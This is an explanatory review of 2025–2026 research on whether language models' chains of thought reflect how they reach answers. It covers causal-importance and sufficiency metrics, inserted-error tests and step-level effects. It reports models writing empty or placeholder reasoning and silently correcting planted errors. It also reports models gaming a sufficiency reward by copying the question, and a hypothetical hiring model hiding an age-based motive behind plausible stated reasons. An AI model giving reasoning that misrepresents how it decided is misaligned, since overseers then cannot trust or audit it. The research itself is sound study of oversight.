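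In April 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed two measures for chains of thought. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the chain, and sufficiency is whether someone else could get the answer from the chain alone. Neither measure depends on whether the steps are valid.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after its first *k* tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that it gives its original answer at that point, and *p<sub>T</sub>* the probability after all *T* tokens. Causal importance is the average difference between the two:

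$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as a yes-or-no distribution. It is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

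Suppose a model would give its final answer with probability 0.02 at any point in the first 80% of its chain, and with probability 0.98 after that. The divergence between 0.02 and 0.98 is about 0.60, so the causal importance is 0.8 × 0.60, or 0.48. If the probability is already 0.95 at the start and reaches 0.98 only at the end, the causal importance is about 0.003, and the answer was effectively determined before the model wrote the chain.

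To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the stated answer from the chain and have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, use the remaining text to reach an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For example, "I will fill in the grid so that every row contains each digit once" should score 0, because nobody can work out the solution from that sentence without seeing the puzzle. The test is lenient, because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step.

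### Forty tasks, mostly puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only reinforcement learning on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that programs can generate and check. Most are puzzles or symbol manipulation, such as solving small sudokus, rotating a matrix or sorting words. A minority are mathematical, such as geometry and simple equations.

Training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Some chains had almost no content. On the small sudokus, the model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave an answer. On another grid puzzle, a Llama model of similar size wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, by the end of training.

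The researchers then repeated the training with the model forced to answer without a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model learned about as well without a chain; models that wrote chains were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, writing a chain raised accuracy by 18 points.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. This is probably because a model must use its chain to make very large gains but can improve on easier tasks without one. The theorem on answer-only training assumes that sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, which is not true if the model ignores its chain.

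Model size may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter version ended with low scores on most tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

### The mathematics results

The results were better on the hardest MATH problems, where answer-only training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 11% to 56%, its causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that the puzzle results may understate how much answer-only training helps on difficult mathematics.

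However, a solution that Yu and colleagues print from the end of this run has a serious error. The problem asks for the area of the region above *y* = |*x*| and below *y* = 3 − |*x*|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area.

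A second model could easily recover 4.5 from this text, and the first model's answer may well have depended on the text. The solution could therefore score well on both measures, even though a competent step judge should reject it.

### Two ways to raise the scores

Yu and colleagues found two remedies for chains that the model doesn't use. The first is to train the model to imitate a few written solutions before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. The model imitated the reasoning but not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

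| Written solutions imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy reached only about 30% without written solutions and roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. In Uesato and colleagues' 2022 comparison, written solutions also accounted for much of the reduction in reasoning errors.

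The second remedy adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring.

Neither reward depends on whether the steps are valid. In one example from the model trained for sufficiency, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make the string 11111000000 alternate between 0 and 1. Three swaps are enough. The model counts ten swaps for each of two patterns and then concludes that the minimum is −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

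A model may also learn to score well on one measure of faithfulness without becoming more faithful in general. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) guards against this by building preference pairs from one measure and keeping the others for evaluation.

### What happens when someone inserts a mistake?

Another way to test whether a model uses its chain is to put an error into the chain. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) did this with 7,186 problems from seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened these texts, and people reviewed a sample. Each test placed the flawed text at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

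Suppose a model normally simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, and the inserted text contains a mistaken argument for 1/8. The model might follow the argument and answer 1/8, or point out the mistake and answer 1/4. It might also answer 1/4 without mentioning the mistake, so that the reader sees an argument for 1/8 followed by the answer 1/4. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

The test includes only cases where the inserted text disagrees with the model's original reasoning. To pass, the model must give an answer that agrees with its reasoning, both with and without the inserted text, unless it explicitly explains why it changed its mind. The inserted text must also change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

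Twelve open models failed 49.7% of the time. They passed 28.1% of the mathematics tests and 24.2% of the coding tests, but 70.2% of the legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a local error in mathematics or code before it can finish, which gives it more chances to fix errors silently. A legal question leaves more room to continue a weak argument.

The pass rule may make the mathematics results look worse than they are. A model that openly identifies the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer also fails under the published formulas, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. In mathematics, a reader would want the model to do this. But in most failures, the answer didn't fit the reasoning after the insertion, so the rule can't explain all of them.

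The researchers also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. The table shows how often each version passed.

| Version | MiMo | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After imitating written solutions | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Han and colleagues think the drop occurs because the reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and formatting, not agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The drop may also occur because the training made the models better at catching mistakes, which this test can count as a failure. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a drop, since a version of MiMo trained with it but without the imitation stage passed 58.7% of the time.

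### Which steps does the answer depend on?

A chain as a whole can affect the model's answer even if many of its steps don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimated the effect of each step by slightly changing its numbers and measuring how far the probability of the final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. The second test is useful because a model may do the same calculation twice, in which case changing one copy could have no effect while the other is intact.

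On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B had an average effect of 0.005 or less. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was removed. Some of the unused steps were checks. In one example, the researchers changed numbers earlier in the chain but left a correct check in place. A step judge would approve that check, but the model didn't use it and gave a wrong answer.

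Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used internal signals from nine open models to estimate when each one settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when its text first stated that answer. The internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised while the model was still writing.

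A reader may need such steps even if the model gets no use from them. In the earlier problem about the smallest number with six divisors, a model may settle on 12 early, but the reader still needs proof that no smaller number works.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) describes a training method that withholds the reward from a correct solution if a detector finds that too much of it comes after the point where the model could already give the right answer. On programming problems, the share of chains that the detector flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. But in mathematics, a model trained this way might learn to leave out the proof once it could give the answer. Parekh and Goyal point out that a step can be correct and still come after the model has settled on its answer, so a step judge and their detector provide different information.

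### Does step-level training make models use their steps?

Nobody appears to have published measurements of causal importance, as Yu and colleagues define it, for models trained on step labels. Lin and colleagues report Step-KTO results for final answers and detected errors, but not for whether the answer depends on the chain.

Some step-level methods aim for reasoning that is "faithful" in a different sense from showing how the model got its answer. For example, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) rewards each sentence in a chain that is consistent with a given source passage. A model could write such sentences after it had already chosen its answer.

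Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. For GSM8K problems that a model had answered correctly, they changed an operation in the chain, for example by replacing a minus sign with a plus sign, and checked whether the answer changed.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
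| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Process supervision | 82.1% | 45.7% |
| Process reward model | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Their own method | 80.5% | 85.1% |

Akter and colleagues' method directly trains the model to change its answer when the reasoning is corrupted, so its high score is unsurprising. The two middle rows are more relevant here, and they suggest that process feedback can make answers depend more on the chain even when training doesn't reward that dependence. But Akter and colleagues say little about how they trained these comparison models, so it's hard to know what caused the difference.

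One of their examples also shows a problem with the test. Jessie has $20 and buys four packs of crayons at $2 each. The original chain ends with 20 − 8 = 12, and the corrupted one with 20 + 8 = 12. The ordinary model still answers 12, which the researchers interpret as ignoring the chain. But the corrupted line also ends in 12, so the model may have copied that number. Their own model answers 28, which requires redoing the sum.

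*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found in a test on 7-billion-parameter models that corrupting the answer text at the end of a chain had about seven times as much effect as corrupting the middle. The paper warns that such tests may detect where the answer appears in the text rather than which steps produced it, and that step judges could have the same weakness.

### Checking a proof and explaining an answer

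Someone who only wants to check a proof doesn't need to know how the model got its answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it, and mathematicians often guess a result first and prove it later. A proof can therefore be valid even if its steps had little effect on the model's answer, and step labels can test that validity as long as the judge also notices missing steps.

Whether a valid chain shows how the model got its answer matters, for example, to a researcher who uses contest problems to measure reasoning ability. The researcher needs to know whether the model solved the problems or remembered the answers.

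The problem is more serious in areas such as hiring, where there may be no proof to check. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and writes that the applicant has little experience and the job requires a lot. Both statements may be true, and the conclusion may follow from them, even if the model actually rejected the applicant because of age. A step judge would find nothing wrong. Training a model to produce reasoning that the judge approves can also make that reasoning less revealing, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the judge penalises.

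The two aims can even conflict. When a written step is wrong, a model that always follows its steps will reach a wrong answer, so a model that silently corrects the mistake will be right more often. A user who only needs the answer may prefer the silent correction, but it makes the chain less useful for understanding or predicting the model.
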